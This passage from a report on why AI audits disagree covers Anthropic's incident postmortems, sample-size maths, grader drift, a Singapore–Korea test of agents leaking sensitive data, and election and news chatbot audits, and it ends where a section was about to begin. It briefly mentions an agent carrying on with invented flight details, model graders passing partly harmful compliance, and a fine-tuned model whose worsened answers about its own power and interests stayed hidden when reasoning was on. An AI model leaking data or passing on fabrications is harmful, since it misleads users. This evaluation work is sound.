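Replacing a retired model with a current one can change the set-up as well. In the same study, eight of 11 current models failed a task with a tight limit on output length but succeeded with a more generous limit. Many current models write out their reasoning before answering, which uses up the allowance. An auditor who kept the old limit might mistake truncated answers for a loss of ability.

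### Three overlapping faults

Providers know what they changed, so their incident reports can identify causes that outsiders can't. Anthropic's September 2025 report, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, describes three faults that degraded Claude's responses in August and early September.

| Fault | Began | Models | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | Some requests went to servers configured for much longer texts |
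| Output corruption | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Occasional Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or syntax errors in code |
| Token-selection error | 25–26 August | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | The most likely token sometimes dropped out of consideration |

The routing error at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the error much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Routing was also "sticky", so after one request had gone to the wrong server, later ones in the same exchange were likely to go there too.

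The problem was far rarer on other companies' platforms. On Amazon's Bedrock service, misrouted traffic peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google Cloud's Vertex AI it stayed below 0.0004%. Two auditors who tested Sonnet 4 on the same day could therefore have had very different chances of encountering the fault if they had bought access from different companies.

The token-selection error would have been especially easy to mistake for ordinary randomness. It came from a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens. The shortcut gave completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The fault also depended on which operations ran before it and whether engineers had turned on debugging tools.

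Anthropic had tested its changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and released them to small groups first. It gives several reasons why these checks missed the faults. The evaluations did not capture the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and the company relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. The three faults produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the complaints looked random. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with a routine traffic change.

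Anthropic said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems. A test on a separate, correctly configured server can't reveal a routing error, however many prompts it includes.

### How many requests it takes to see a fault

A fault that affects few requests is hard to detect even on the live system. Anthropic did not say how much worse the misrouted responses were, so suppose Claude normally succeeds at 80% of an auditor's tasks and the fault lowers this to 30% on the requests it affects. If it affects a share *f* of requests, the overall success rate falls by *d* = 0.5*f*.

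The auditor compares a period before the fault with a period during it. To have 80% power with a false-alarm limit of 5%, the number of independent requests needed in each period is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

where *p* is the normal success rate. The value 1.96 comes from the false-alarm limit and 0.84 from the desired power.

| Share of requests hit | Overall success rate | Drop | Requests per period |
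|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 79.6% | 0.4 points | about 157,000 |
| 16% | 72% | 8 points | about 390 |

The share is 20 times larger in the second row, and the required number is about 400 (20²) times smaller because it is inversely proportional to the square of the drop. The formula uses the normal variance for both periods. With each period's own variance, the required numbers are about 158,000 and 444.

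An audit with 1,000 requests per period would detect the 16% fault about 99% of the time. It would flag the 0.8% fault only about 6% of the time, hardly more often than it would flag an unchanged system. Even if sending the same prompts in both periods halved the variance, the auditor would need about 78,000 requests to detect the smaller fault reliably.

Looking for a specific symptom can require checking far fewer responses. If a fault produced an unmistakable symptom in 0.8% of responses, such as Thai characters in an English answer, an auditor who checked 373 responses would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Anthropic added a check for unexpected characters after the incident, but such checks find only the symptoms they were designed to detect.

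### Why sticky routing breaks the calculation

The formula assumes that each request hits or misses the fault independently. With sticky routing, requests in the same session tend to all hit it or all miss it. In the extreme case, where the first request determines the server for the whole session, an auditor who sent all 157,000 requests in one session would have a 99.2% chance of never hitting the 0.8% fault.

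Stickiness can also make two auditors disagree. Suppose the fault affects 16% of sessions and each auditor uses a single session. The probability that exactly one of them gets a faulty server is 2 × 0.16 × 0.84, or about 27%. That auditor would measure a success rate of about 30%, and the other about 80%. Each could send thousands of prompts, get a precise result and be confident that the other had made a mistake.

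Using several sessions reduces the problem. If *ρ* is the correlation between the results of two requests in the same session, and each session contains *m* requests, the variance of the measured success rate is larger than it would be for independent requests by the factor

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

When the fault affects 16% of sessions, the variance between sessions is 0.16 × 0.84 × 0.5² = 0.0336 and the total variance is 0.72 × 0.28 = 0.2016, so *ρ* is 1/6. With 20 requests per session, the factor is 1 + 19/6, or about 4.2. The auditor then needs about 1,230 requests per period instead of 444.

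The real routing was less extreme because later requests were likely, but not certain, to reach the same server. An auditor would also not know *ρ* in advance. Starting a new session for each request avoids most of this problem, unless the routing also depends on the account. If the audit needs long sessions, the auditor should treat each session as one unit when calculating the uncertainty. Kaplan similarly resamples whole questions, because the answers to the six paraphrases of each question are correlated.

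### Changes to Claude Code that left the API alone

Seven months later, Anthropic published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traces another wave of complaints to three changes. All three affected Claude Code and two related products, but not the API.

| Dates in 2026 | Change | Models |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March – 7 April | Default effort lowered from high to medium | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
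| 26 March – 10 April | A bug discarded earlier reasoning | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| 16 – 20 April | A new system prompt instruction limited the length of answers | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default effort because Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. It explained the change in the product and let users switch back, but most kept the default. An auditor who used the default settings before and after that date would have tested two configurations under one name.

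The bug came from an attempt to make old sessions resume faster. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete Claude's earlier reasoning once, but it did so on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude therefore kept losing track of why it had made its previous choices. An automated audit that ran each session without a break would never have triggered the bug.

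Anthropic's own staff also had trouble reproducing the bug. An unrelated internal experiment interfered, and a change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

The third change was an instruction limiting Claude to 25 words between tool calls and, unless the task needed more detail, 100 words in its final answer. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines of the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the instruction. If the drop was three percentage points from a baseline of 80%, an outside auditor would need about 2,900 independent requests per period to detect it with 80% power.

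The dates of the changes matter as much as the size of their effects. None of the three changes was active on 12 April, so an auditor who tested Sonnet 4.6 on 1 March and again on 12 April could have found no difference and concluded that nothing had changed in between. A second auditor who tested on 1 April would have encountered both the lower effort and the bug. Because the API was unaffected, an auditor who tested both the API and Claude Code on each date could have narrowed the cause to the product.

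The effort setting can hide changes in the underlying model. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small reasoning model, on medical advice and increased the share that was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model's answers to questions about its own power and interests looked no worse than those of a model trained on correct advice until the harmful share reached 90%. With reasoning off, the answers got steadily worse as the share rose. Kaplan made these changes deliberately and in a small model, but the result suggests that an auditor who tests at only one effort level can miss a change that users at another level would notice.

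Both reports are Anthropic's own accounts, and outsiders can't check the percentages or confirm that there were no other causes. The reports still give a more specific explanation than any outside test could have.

### When the grader changes

Providers can change a hosted model grader in the same ways, and auditors can check for this by having the grader rescore a fixed set of stored outputs, called anchors. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tested how well this works in continuous monitoring. The anchors were chatbot answers that people had rated, and the current grader rescored one after every few new outputs. The human ratings aren't needed to detect a shift, but they show whether the shift brought the grader closer to people's judgement.

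Li imitated an unannounced update by replacing the grader Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash partway through a stream of 1,200 outputs. The new grader was slightly more lenient, raising average scores by up to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method detected the change in all 60 runs with 200 anchors and one regrading after every five outputs, but in only four runs with 50 anchors and one regrading after every 20 outputs. On a second dataset, of text summaries, the method detected the same change in 50 of 60 runs with the larger anchor set.

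Successful detections in the first dataset had a median delay of about 500 outputs. An auditor who published during that delay would have reported scores from two different graders as if they came from one.

Repeatedly testing the anchors with an ordinary significance test raises too many false alarms. When Li tried this on streams in which nothing changed, it raised a false alarm in 75% of them. Li's method, which accumulates evidence by betting, much like the test by Richter and colleagues, raised false alarms in two of 60 streams.

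If the anchor set is too small, an auditor can mistake a change in the grader for a change in the system under test. When Li made the grader much stricter, the falling scores also set off the alarm for the system. Li's rule attributes the drop to the grader if the anchor alarm comes before the system alarm or soon after it. The rule did so in all 60 runs with the larger anchor set, but with the smaller one it wrongly attributed the drop to the system in 48 of 60 runs because the anchor alarm came too late.

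Even with enough anchors, the rule attributes both alarms to the grader if they go off close together, although the system may have changed as well. To check whether it did, the auditor has to grade old and new outputs with the same version of the grader.

### What an average shift leaves out

Changing the grader can change which items rank highest, as well as raise or lower every score. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open models score the same machine learning research proposals and measured how much the versions differed on which proposals ranked in the top 30%. The last column subtracts the change seen when the same version scored everything twice.

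| Replacement | Average shift, in standard deviations | Share of top 30% that changed | Change beyond repeat noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 14 points |

Switching between the Gemma versions shifted the average score the least, by an amount chance could explain, but it caused by far the most reordering of proposals beyond repeat noise. The new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter than the old one on weak proposals and 0.43 more lenient on strong ones, and these differences largely cancelled out in the average. An auditor who compared only the anchor set's average score before and after the switch could have concluded that the grader was stable.

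Mistral's new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score, even though it still wrote a specific assessment of each one. Rewording the grading prompt restored some of the variation in scores. The same version could still distinguish good from bad on a set of code reviews, so a grader that works on one task may fail on another.

The choice of anchors also affects the measured change between versions. Zhang and Yang chose some of their 48 anchors because they were clearly sound or clearly flawed. On these anchors, the Gemma shift was 0.30 standard deviations, nearly three times as large as on the other proposals. For the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the anchors instead understated the difference. The two versions' scores fell on opposite sides of the pass mark for 12.5% of the anchors but for 33% of the larger set. Anchors should therefore resemble the outputs that the audit grades,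 including the borderline ones.

### When the old grader is gone

Once the provider retires the old grader, one cell of the exchange grid stays empty, but the auditor can still use the anchors to estimate a correction. For GPT-5.5, a correction fitted to the anchors reduced disagreement over the pass mark from 33% to 19% of proposals, only partly restoring the old standard.

No formula based on the scores alone can recover the rest. Two outputs that got the same score from the old grader may get different scores from the new one, because the new one weighs qualities differently. A correction can shift or stretch the whole scale, but it can't restore the original order of two outputs that the new grader has reordered. Zhang and Yang found that, for both Qwen and Gemma, a linear correction removed less than 8% of the variation in how far proposals' scores had moved.

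The auditor also loses the chance to measure the old grader's repeat noise. Suppose an anchor passed under the old grader, which scored it only once, and fails under the new one. The anchor might have failed if the old grader had scored it again. With three or more stored gradings per anchor, the auditor can estimate how often the old grader gave different verdicts on the same anchor, and so how many of the changed verdicts repeat noise could explain.

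Auditors can avoid most of this loss with open models by keeping a copy of the weights. Wolfrath and colleagues recommend storing the weights with the published study when its results need to be reproducible for a long time. Auditors also have to keep the grading prompt, settings and serving software.

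## Comparisons of several auditors testing the same system

Few organisations have audited the same AI systems side by side and published both sets of results. The closest to a controlled comparison comes from the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea, which gave the same tasks to the same AI agents but each built their own software to run the tests (Baek, Noh and colleagues, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents in Realistic Scenarios*, June 2026).

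### The Singapore–Korea evaluation

Each institute wrote six scenarios in which an agent does routine office work with sensitive information within reach. In one, the agent arranges a meeting with another company and emails everyone a summary of the previous meeting, but the notes from that meeting also mention possibly suing the company. Each scenario has a list of yes/no criteria for correctness (whether the agent did the task) and safety (whether it kept sensitive information from the wrong people).

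The institutes tested three agents, called Models A, B and C, and ran each scenario ten times per agent. In both pipelines, a fourth model, Model D, played the user and graded every run against the same criteria, but much else differed between the pipelines.

| | Singapore | Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Test software | Built in-house | Based on Inspect AI, an open framework from UK AISI |
| Limit on each run | 60 steps | 150 messages |
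| Tools | Simulated or run locally | Live or run locally |
| Simulated user | Talks with the agent directly | Replies when the agent calls a tool |

The next table counts the runs in which an agent met every correctness and safety criterion. Singapore has fewer runs on Korea's scenarios because it left out 17 that reached the step limit.

| Scenarios written by | Agent | Singapore's pipeline | Korea's pipeline |
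|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A | 10 of 60 | 9 of 60 |
| Singapore | B | 35 of 60 | 21 of 60 |
| Singapore | C | 14 of 60 | 16 of 60 |
| Korea | A | 12 of 56 | 12 of 60 |
| Korea | B | 20 of 55 | 19 of 60 |
| Korea | C | 10 of 52 | 11 of 60 |

Five of the six pairs of success rates differ by less than five percentage points. The exception is Model B on Singapore's scenarios, where it succeeded in 58% of runs in one pipeline and 35% in the other.

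### Whether chance could explain the gap

The usual test for two proportions divides the gap by its standard error. The two pipelines together had 56 successes in 120 runs, or 46.7%, so

*z* = (0.583 − 0.350) / √(0.467 × 0.533 × 2/60) = 2.6

If the two pipelines had the same true success rate, a gap this large would occur about 1% of the time in a comparison chosen in advance. But this gap is the largest of six, and the chance that at least one of six comparisons would show such a gap is about 6%.

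The six comparisons can also be tested together by adding up their squared *z* values, which gives 7.1. Chance alone would give 6 on average, and 7.1 or more about 31% of the time. This combined test is poor at detecting a real difference in only one of the six comparisons, so it doesn't rule out a real gap for Model B. For full success, the differences are no larger overall than output variance could produce, although Baek and colleagues say the differences in scores show how hard it is to reproduce results with independently built pipelines.

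Clustering weakens the evidence further, because the 60 runs come from only six scenarios and a quirk of one pipeline could change the results of all ten runs of a scenario at once. Model B succeeded in every run of one onboarding scenario in both pipelines, so the gap of 14 runs comes from the other five. Even if Singapore's pipeline did better in all five, a sign test, which counts only which pipeline did better in each scenario, would give a p-value of 2 × 0.5⁵, or about 6%.

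If the claim covers only these six scenarios, clustering matters less and the test on individual runs is reasonable, because the scenarios are fixed. A claim about office work in general rests on a sample of only six scenarios.

The gap is also entirely in correctness. Model B was fully safe in all 60 of Singapore's runs and in 59 of Korea's, so the institutes agree on safety, which matters most to a safety auditor. The correctness gap partly comes from all-or-nothing scoring. Model B missed 28 of 320 correctness criteria in Singapore's pipeline and 46 of 320 in Korea's, a gap of under six percentage points. Because most failed runs missed only one criterion, this became a 23-point gap in the share of fully successful runs.

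### What sharing a grader rules out

Model D graded both sets of runs against the same criteria, so the gap can't come from one institute using a stricter grading model or rubric. It could still come from variation in Model D's grades when it grades the same run more than once, or from the different formats in which the two pipelines store runs, since failures may be easier to spot in one format than in the other.

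People checked about a tenth of the runs. They agreed with Model D on 405 of 408 criteria in Singapore's sample and 390 of 408 in Korea's. For Model B on Singapore's scenarios, they agreed on 61 of 61 criteria in Singapore's sample and 59 of 61 in Korea's. If Model D had wrongly failed 2 in every 61 criteria in Korea's runs, those errors would account for about 10 of the 18 extra missed criteria. But two cases are too few to establish a rate, and Model D may have wrongly passed those two criteria instead.

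Most disagreements with human reviewers were over how to apply the criteria. In one run, the agent was supposed to summarise a list of software issues and remove any secrets. It read only the titles and never opened the issues containing the secrets. Model D marked the run as safe, while the human reviewer marked the criterion as not applicable because the agent had never faced the risk. Because both institutes used Model D as a grader, both sets of results follow its interpretation, whether or not it is right.

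Model D plays the user and samples its replies just as the agents do, so an audit that repeats whole conversations measures the variation of the agent and the simulated user together. In about 5% of Singapore's runs, mostly with Model B, the simulated user began acting as the assistant. Baek and colleagues found that these conversations usually recovered, with no apparent effect on scores. In a flight-booking scenario, the simulated user once invented a confirmation number and flight times, and the agent carried on with the false details.

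### Unfinished runs and missing checks

On Korea's scenarios, the institutes differ more in the share of correctness criteria met than in the number of full successes. One likely reason is that they treated runs that made no progress differently. Singapore excluded the 17 runs that reached its limit. Korea had no such exclusions, and 15 of its runs with Models B and C met no correctness criteria. All of Singapore's remaining runs with those two models met at least one.

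The middle column below puts the excluded runs back and assumes that they met none of their criteria.

| Agent | Singapore, as published | Singapore, unfinished runs as zero | Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 86.4% | 81.3% | 90.2% |
| B | 93.5% | 86.5% | 84.5% |
| C | 89.7% | 79.0% | 74.2% |

The gap between the institutes shrinks from 9 points to 2 for Model B and from 16 to 5 for Model C, but grows from 4 to 9 for Model A. Models A and C also swap places in Singapore's ranking. Some unfinished runs probably met a few criteria, so the fair figures lie between the two Singapore columns. Either rule is acceptable, but auditors who use different rules will disagree even about identical runs.

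Safety scores have a similar problem, because Korea's and Singapore's percentages rest on different sets of checks. An agent that never sends an email can't leak anything in it, so the institutes marked criteria about actions the agent never took as not applicable and left them out. This removed between 4.6% and 19.1% of the safety criteria in Korea's pipeline, depending on the agent and scenarios, and at most 3.0% in Singapore's.

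A reporting error accounts for most of one apparent disagreement. The published safety score for Model A on Singapore's scenarios is 80.0% in Singapore's pipeline and 87.7% in Korea's. But the counts printed beside the Singapore figure are 242 of 284, which is 85.2%. Using that figure reduces the gap from 7.7 points to 2.5. Readers can find the error only because the institutes published the counts.

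The report does not give the dates of the runs, the names or versions of the models, or the temperature. If the institutes ran their tests weeks apart, a provider may have changed an agent or Model D in between. A gap too large for chance could therefore come from a model update, and readers cannot check. If the gap came from the pipelines instead, the tools, the simulated user, the limits or the agent software could have caused it, because all of them differed between the pipelines.

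The institutes could regrade both sets of stored records in one common format, as in the exchange grid, to see how much of the gap comes from grading. They could then run one pipeline with the other's tools or simulated user to test the remaining differences one at a time.

### A joint exercise in nine languages

The Singapore–Korea evaluation grew out of a larger exercise by an international network of AI safety institutes and government offices, which Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *International Joint Testing Exercise*. One strand tested whether two agents, a large closed model and a smaller open one, leaked sensitive information or helped with fraud. It used 156 tasks in each of nine languages.

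Singapore ran the main tests in all nine languages, and participating institutes graded the records in the languages they knew. Having one organisation collect the outputs removes one source of disagreement, but the graders differed by language. The large agent passed 57% of tasks in English, graded by Singapore's annotators, and 47% in Farsi, graded by Canada's. Its safeguards may be weaker in Farsi, or the Canadian annotators may have been stricter. The translated tools also failed more often.

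The main results come from a single run for each language and model, so they don't show how much of the gap comes from output variance. South Korea's institute ran the large agent five times at each of 11 temperatures and found no significant change in its average pass rate, though verdicts on individual tasks may have changed.

The annotators also handled doubtful cases differently, with some choosing pass or fail whenever they could and others more readily marking a task as not applicable. The pass rate divides passes by all tasks, so moving ten doubtful passes to "not applicable" lowers it by 6.4 points. This may explain why the French institute's analysis puts the large agent's English pass rate at 60% and the Canadian institute's at 57%, since leaving about eight tasks out of the total would be enough to produce the difference.

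Two model graders scored the same records as the human graders. The stronger model disagreed with the human verdict on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the weaker one on 23% to 41%. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a summary of the project, gives averages of about 23% and 28%. The model graders were usually more lenient than people. When an agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question, people counted the partial compliance as a failure, but the model graders sometimes passed the agent because it had not finished the task.

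Some of the disagreement came from the language. The Canadian annotators looked for tasks where people gave the English and Farsi records the same verdict but a model grader gave them different ones. They found this in 5% of tasks for the stronger grader and 15% for the weaker one. This comparison is informative because the same grader judged both versions of each task, although the agents' records also differed between languages.

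Grading disagreement was lower in the later Singapore–Korea evaluation. People and Model D fully agreed on 91.7% of the runs in Singapore's sample, so they disagreed on about 8%, well below the earlier 23%. Disagreement by criterion was lower still, at 0.7% and 4.4%, but each run has many criteria, and one disputed criterion can change the verdict on the whole run. The more specific criteria probably helped, since "no API keys were disclosed in any email" leaves less to interpret than whether an agent behaved safely. The grader and the tasks also changed, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the criteria.

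### Repeated attempts and faulty machines

The other strand of the exercise tested hacking skills. Institutes from the UK, the EU and Australia ran two open models, Model E and Model F, on two sets of puzzles. In each puzzle the agent has to find a hidden string of text, so the answer is either right or wrong and no grader has to judge it. The agents tried every puzzle ten times.

On Intercode, the easier set, Model F solved 45 of the 79 puzzles (57%) on some of its ten attempts but not on others. Model E did so on 39 (49%). These counts set upper and lower bounds on how often two auditors would disagree if each used only one of the ten attempts. A random pair of attempts conflicts 20% of the time if the agent solved the puzzle once or nine times in ten, and 56% of the time if it solved it five times. For Model F, the auditors would therefore reach opposite results on between 11% and 32%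 of all the puzzles, even though they used the same agent and scoring rule.

Model E's average score on Intercode fell by 39% as the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15, while Model F's hardly changed. (The report's closing summary reverses the two models.) Model F ran with extra settings that stopped it from choosing very unlikely tokens, which may explain why its score held steady. Two auditors who used different temperatures could therefore agree about Model F but disagree sharply about Model E.

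The exercise is less informative about differences between the institutes. The institutes first ran a common baseline to align their set-ups, then each changed different settings. The main analysis, a hierarchical model, has terms for temperature, prompts, tools and token limits but none for the institute. If one institute's machines were slower or less reliable, the effect would appear to come from whichever setting that institute had changed.

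Some of the test machines were faulty. Seah and colleagues searched the Intercode records for phrases such as "Service unavailable" and found signs of a fault in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. One puzzle required a file from the internet that the test machine couldn't reach, although the file opened normally in a web browser. Both models failed that puzzle on all ten attempts. In another puzzle, the instructions gave the wrong name for a file, which directly caused four failures in ten attempts.

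These faults could change the comparison between the models. In related baseline runs, Model E solved 67.5% of the Intercode puzzles and Model F 56.5%, a lead of 11 points. If the same shares of failures in these runs involved faults, excluding those attempts would raise the rates to about 70% and 68% and shrink the lead to two points.

That calculation exaggerates the correction. It removes attempts that failed with a fault but keeps those that succeeded despite one. A keyword search can also count an error that the agent caused, such as a program that ran too long, as a machine fault. A fairer rule would exclude a puzzle for both models, whatever the result, once someone has confirmed that the environment was broken. Auditors can do this only if they have kept the full records.

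### Audits of voting answers

Public audits rarely share tasks or graders, so their headline figures are harder to compare. Several tested chatbots' answers to questions about the November 2026 US midterm elections. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) describes a test of seven chatbots, done for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, in which 14% of October's answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), by ISD, a research group that studies disinformation, gives a figure of 29% for general questions in English.

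Much of that gap comes from the definition of a bad answer. ISD's 29% includes incomplete or unclear answers, which made up 16% of the total. Another 6% were outdated and 6% were inaccurate. Counting only those last two categories gives 12%, close to the 14% in the other audit, so there is no longer a large disagreement to explain. The close match could be a coincidence, since the audits used different prompts.

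Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study by Forum AI with much worse results. Nearly 36% of answers about elections contained a factual error, and 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Forum AI asked four chatbots about a wide range of news topics, and questions about elections can cover far more than how to vote. Without the individual questions and answers, nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from harder questions, stricter grading or earlier versions of the chatbots.

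The dispute over Claude in the NPR story concerns how the test was set up. About one in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web.

Both statements could be true. The safeguards may have been missing from the developer interface and made little difference, or the comparison may have been too small to show their effect. If the true error rate were 33% through the developer interface and 15% on the web, an auditor would need about 85 independent answers from each channel to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. Calling the results "comparable" isn't enough to settle the question without the number of answers and errors in each channel, preferably for the same prompts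 on the same day.

Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) states that Claude's safeguards pointed people to reliable sources. An answer can link to an official website and still give the wrong deadline, so this does not contradict the audit either. The same post reports that more than 5% of US conversations on Claude.ai on Election Day were about elections or voting. For judging the effect on those voters, results from the web interface matter more than results from the developer interface, even if the latter is easier to test.

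In 2024, Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reported that, for about half of the answers from five AI models, a majority of testers rated the answer inaccurate. When asked about the findings, Meta pointed to its guidance for developers who build on its model through an API, according to Fortune (2024). The audit's majority rule treats a narrow split among testers the same as a unanimous verdict, so the figure does not show how much they disagreed.

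A chatbot's answers may also depend on who is asking. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* describes research by Adam Berinsky, Chara Podimata and Charles Stewart III on what chatbots tell voters. The researchers said it was too early for firm conclusions about bias or accuracy. If answers do depend on the user, two auditors with different accounts could get different results from the same website on the same day, and an auditor with only one account would mistake one user's experience for everyone's.

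### Audits of news answers

The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC organised a much larger comparison, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 answers to questions about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of all answers and in 76% of Gemini's, more than double the rate for any other assistant.

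The broadcasters used the same core questions and criteria, such as accuracy and sourcing, to keep their judgements comparable. This limits differences between reviewers but does not measure them. If one country's chatbot answers look worse than another's, the cause could be the language, the local news or the strictness of the journalists. Broadcasters that share a language could check for differences in strictness by grading some of each other's answers.

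The comparison between assistants is much more reliable, because the same broadcasters judged all four. Strict grading can't explain why Gemini did so much worse, unless reviewers were harsher on Gemini in particular. Having 22 broadcasters also makes the overall figure of 45% less dependent on any one of them. If their strictness varied with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, this variation would add about 15/√22, or 3.2 points, of uncertainty to that figure.

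### Which disagreements have an identifiable cause

| Disagreement | Best explanation | Missing information |
|---|---|---|
| Model B's success rate in Singapore and Korea | Chance or a set-up difference | More scenarios, run dates and model versions |
| Correctness scores on Korea's scenarios | Partly the treatment of unfinished runs | Scores for the excluded runs |
| Pass rates in different languages | Unknown | Repeated runs, and graders who score two languages |
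| Conflicting attempts at one Intercode puzzle | Mostly output variance, with some machine faults | A manual check of each suspected fault |
| Voting errors of 29% and 14% | Mostly different definitions of an error | Results on shared prompts |
| Claude's voting errors by interface | Unknown | Counts of answers and errors for each interface |
| Gemini's news answers and those of other assistants | A real difference between the products tested | A check for reviewers who were harsher on Gemini |

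The Intercode result can be attributed most confidently to the model's own randomness, because the scoring was fixed and the agents repeated every puzzle. In the other cases with an identified cause, published counts or categories allowed the results to be recalculated under a common rule. Model versions may have differed in the Singapore–Korea comparison and between the voting audits.

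## Designing an audit that keeps the sources apart

Auditors have to plan for every possible cause of disagreement before they collect data, because some causes can't be separated afterwards. The table gives one procedure, with costs for an audit in two waves (rounds of data collection) a few months apart. In each wave, the auditor sends each of 60 prompts to a chatbot five times, and the same two graders score all 300 outputs.

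| Step | What it separates | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the quantity and the decision | Disputes about the standard from measurement error | Staff time |
| 2. Run a small crossed pilot | Output variance, offsets, disagreement over outputs and repeat noise | 60 outputs and 360 gradings, once |
| 3. Draw several outputs per prompt | Output variance from differences between prompts | 300 outputs and 600 gradings per wave |
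| 4. Store full records | Set-up differences from other causes | Little storage, some staff time |
| 5. Regrade a blinded fifth of the outputs | Repeat noise and changes in the graders from changes in the outputs | 120 gradings per wave |
| 6. Interleave runs in time | Passing server conditions from lasting differences | Several sessions per wave |
| 7. Run a self-hosted control model | Changes in tools, scripts or grading from changes in the chatbot | Up to 300 outputs and 600 gradings per wave, and a GPU |
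| 8. Exchange transcripts before disputing a result | Differences in grading from differences in outputs | 600 gradings per auditor |

Steps 1 to 7 require up to 3,000 gradings. At three minutes each, a person would need up to 150 hours, 60 of them for the control model. Model graders are far cheaper, but they need the same checks.

### From the question to the pilot

The auditor first decides whether the result should describe these 60 prompts or all prompts like them. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST as AI 800-3, calls accuracy on the fixed set benchmark accuracy and accuracy on all similar prompts generalized accuracy. The usual standard error, based on the spread of scores across questions, suits generalized accuracy. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the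 publication, it makes intervals for benchmark accuracy too wide. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a fixed benchmark but not on similar questions in general.

The auditor also writes down the smallest change that would matter, the rule for combining graders' verdicts and the comparisons that will decide the outcome. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), for example, corrects its main comparisons for multiple testing and treats the rest as exploratory.

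A pilot could use 20 prompts, three outputs per prompt and three graders who score everything twice. That is enough to separate all the variance components. But with only three graders, the 95% interval for the offset variance would run from about 0.25 to 40 times the estimate, even if the pilot measured each grader's average perfectly.

The pilot also shows how many outputs each prompt needs. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) recommends choosing an interval width in advance and sampling until the intervals are that narrow. UK AISI has released optstop, a tool that keeps sampling where uncertainty is high and stops where estimates are precise or stable enough. Such rules save money on prompts that nearly always give the same verdict, but they need a minimum number of outputs, because a violation rate of 45% is still plausible after five clean ones.

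### Records, regrading and timing

For each output, the auditor should store the full text the model received and returned, the time, account, interface, model name, settings, tool results, error messages and any request number the provider supplies. The auditor should also record the grader's name or version, the grading prompt and every separate score. Most of the expense comes from protecting the records, since transcripts may contain dangerous instructions or personal details.

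Graders should rescore a random fifth of the outputs without seeing their earlier scores, the date or the system's name. *LearnLM* (2024) similarly hid the systems' identities while sorting experts' comments into themes. In the second wave, the auditor mixes an anchor set of stored first-wave outputs with the new ones.

Interleaving means running every system and set-up in each session, in random order. An auditor who tests the website on Monday and the API on Tuesday can't tell a difference between interfaces from a difference between days. Spreading each wave over several days also makes the result depend less on any one day. Defence testers have the same problem, and Mobility Engineering Tech's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* describes how a random effect for each day lets them generalise beyond the few days they observed. If a chatbot's violation rate varies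 from day to day with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, that variation adds 3 points of uncertainty to the result of a one-day wave and 1.3 points to that of a five-day wave.

### A control model and an exchange

The control is an open-weight model that the auditor runs on its own computer, with the same weights, software and settings in both waves. The auditor sends it the same prompts with the same scripts and tools, and the same graders score its outputs. If its violation rate rises by more than chance would explain, something in the tools, scripts or grading has changed. The control is most useful in tests of agents, where a website or a simulated user may change between waves. For plain questions, deterministic serving should reproduce the control's earlier outputs exactly, so the auditor can check the scripts by comparing the two sets of outputs, without new grading.

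Parts of the audit may have changed even if the control is stable. The control does not pass through the provider's website, so changes there would not affect it, and the graders' standards may shift for the chatbot's style of answer but not for the control's.

If two auditors report different results, they should grade each other's stored outputs before either disputes the other's result. This needs no new outputs, so it still works if the provider has retired the model.

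### A two-wave example

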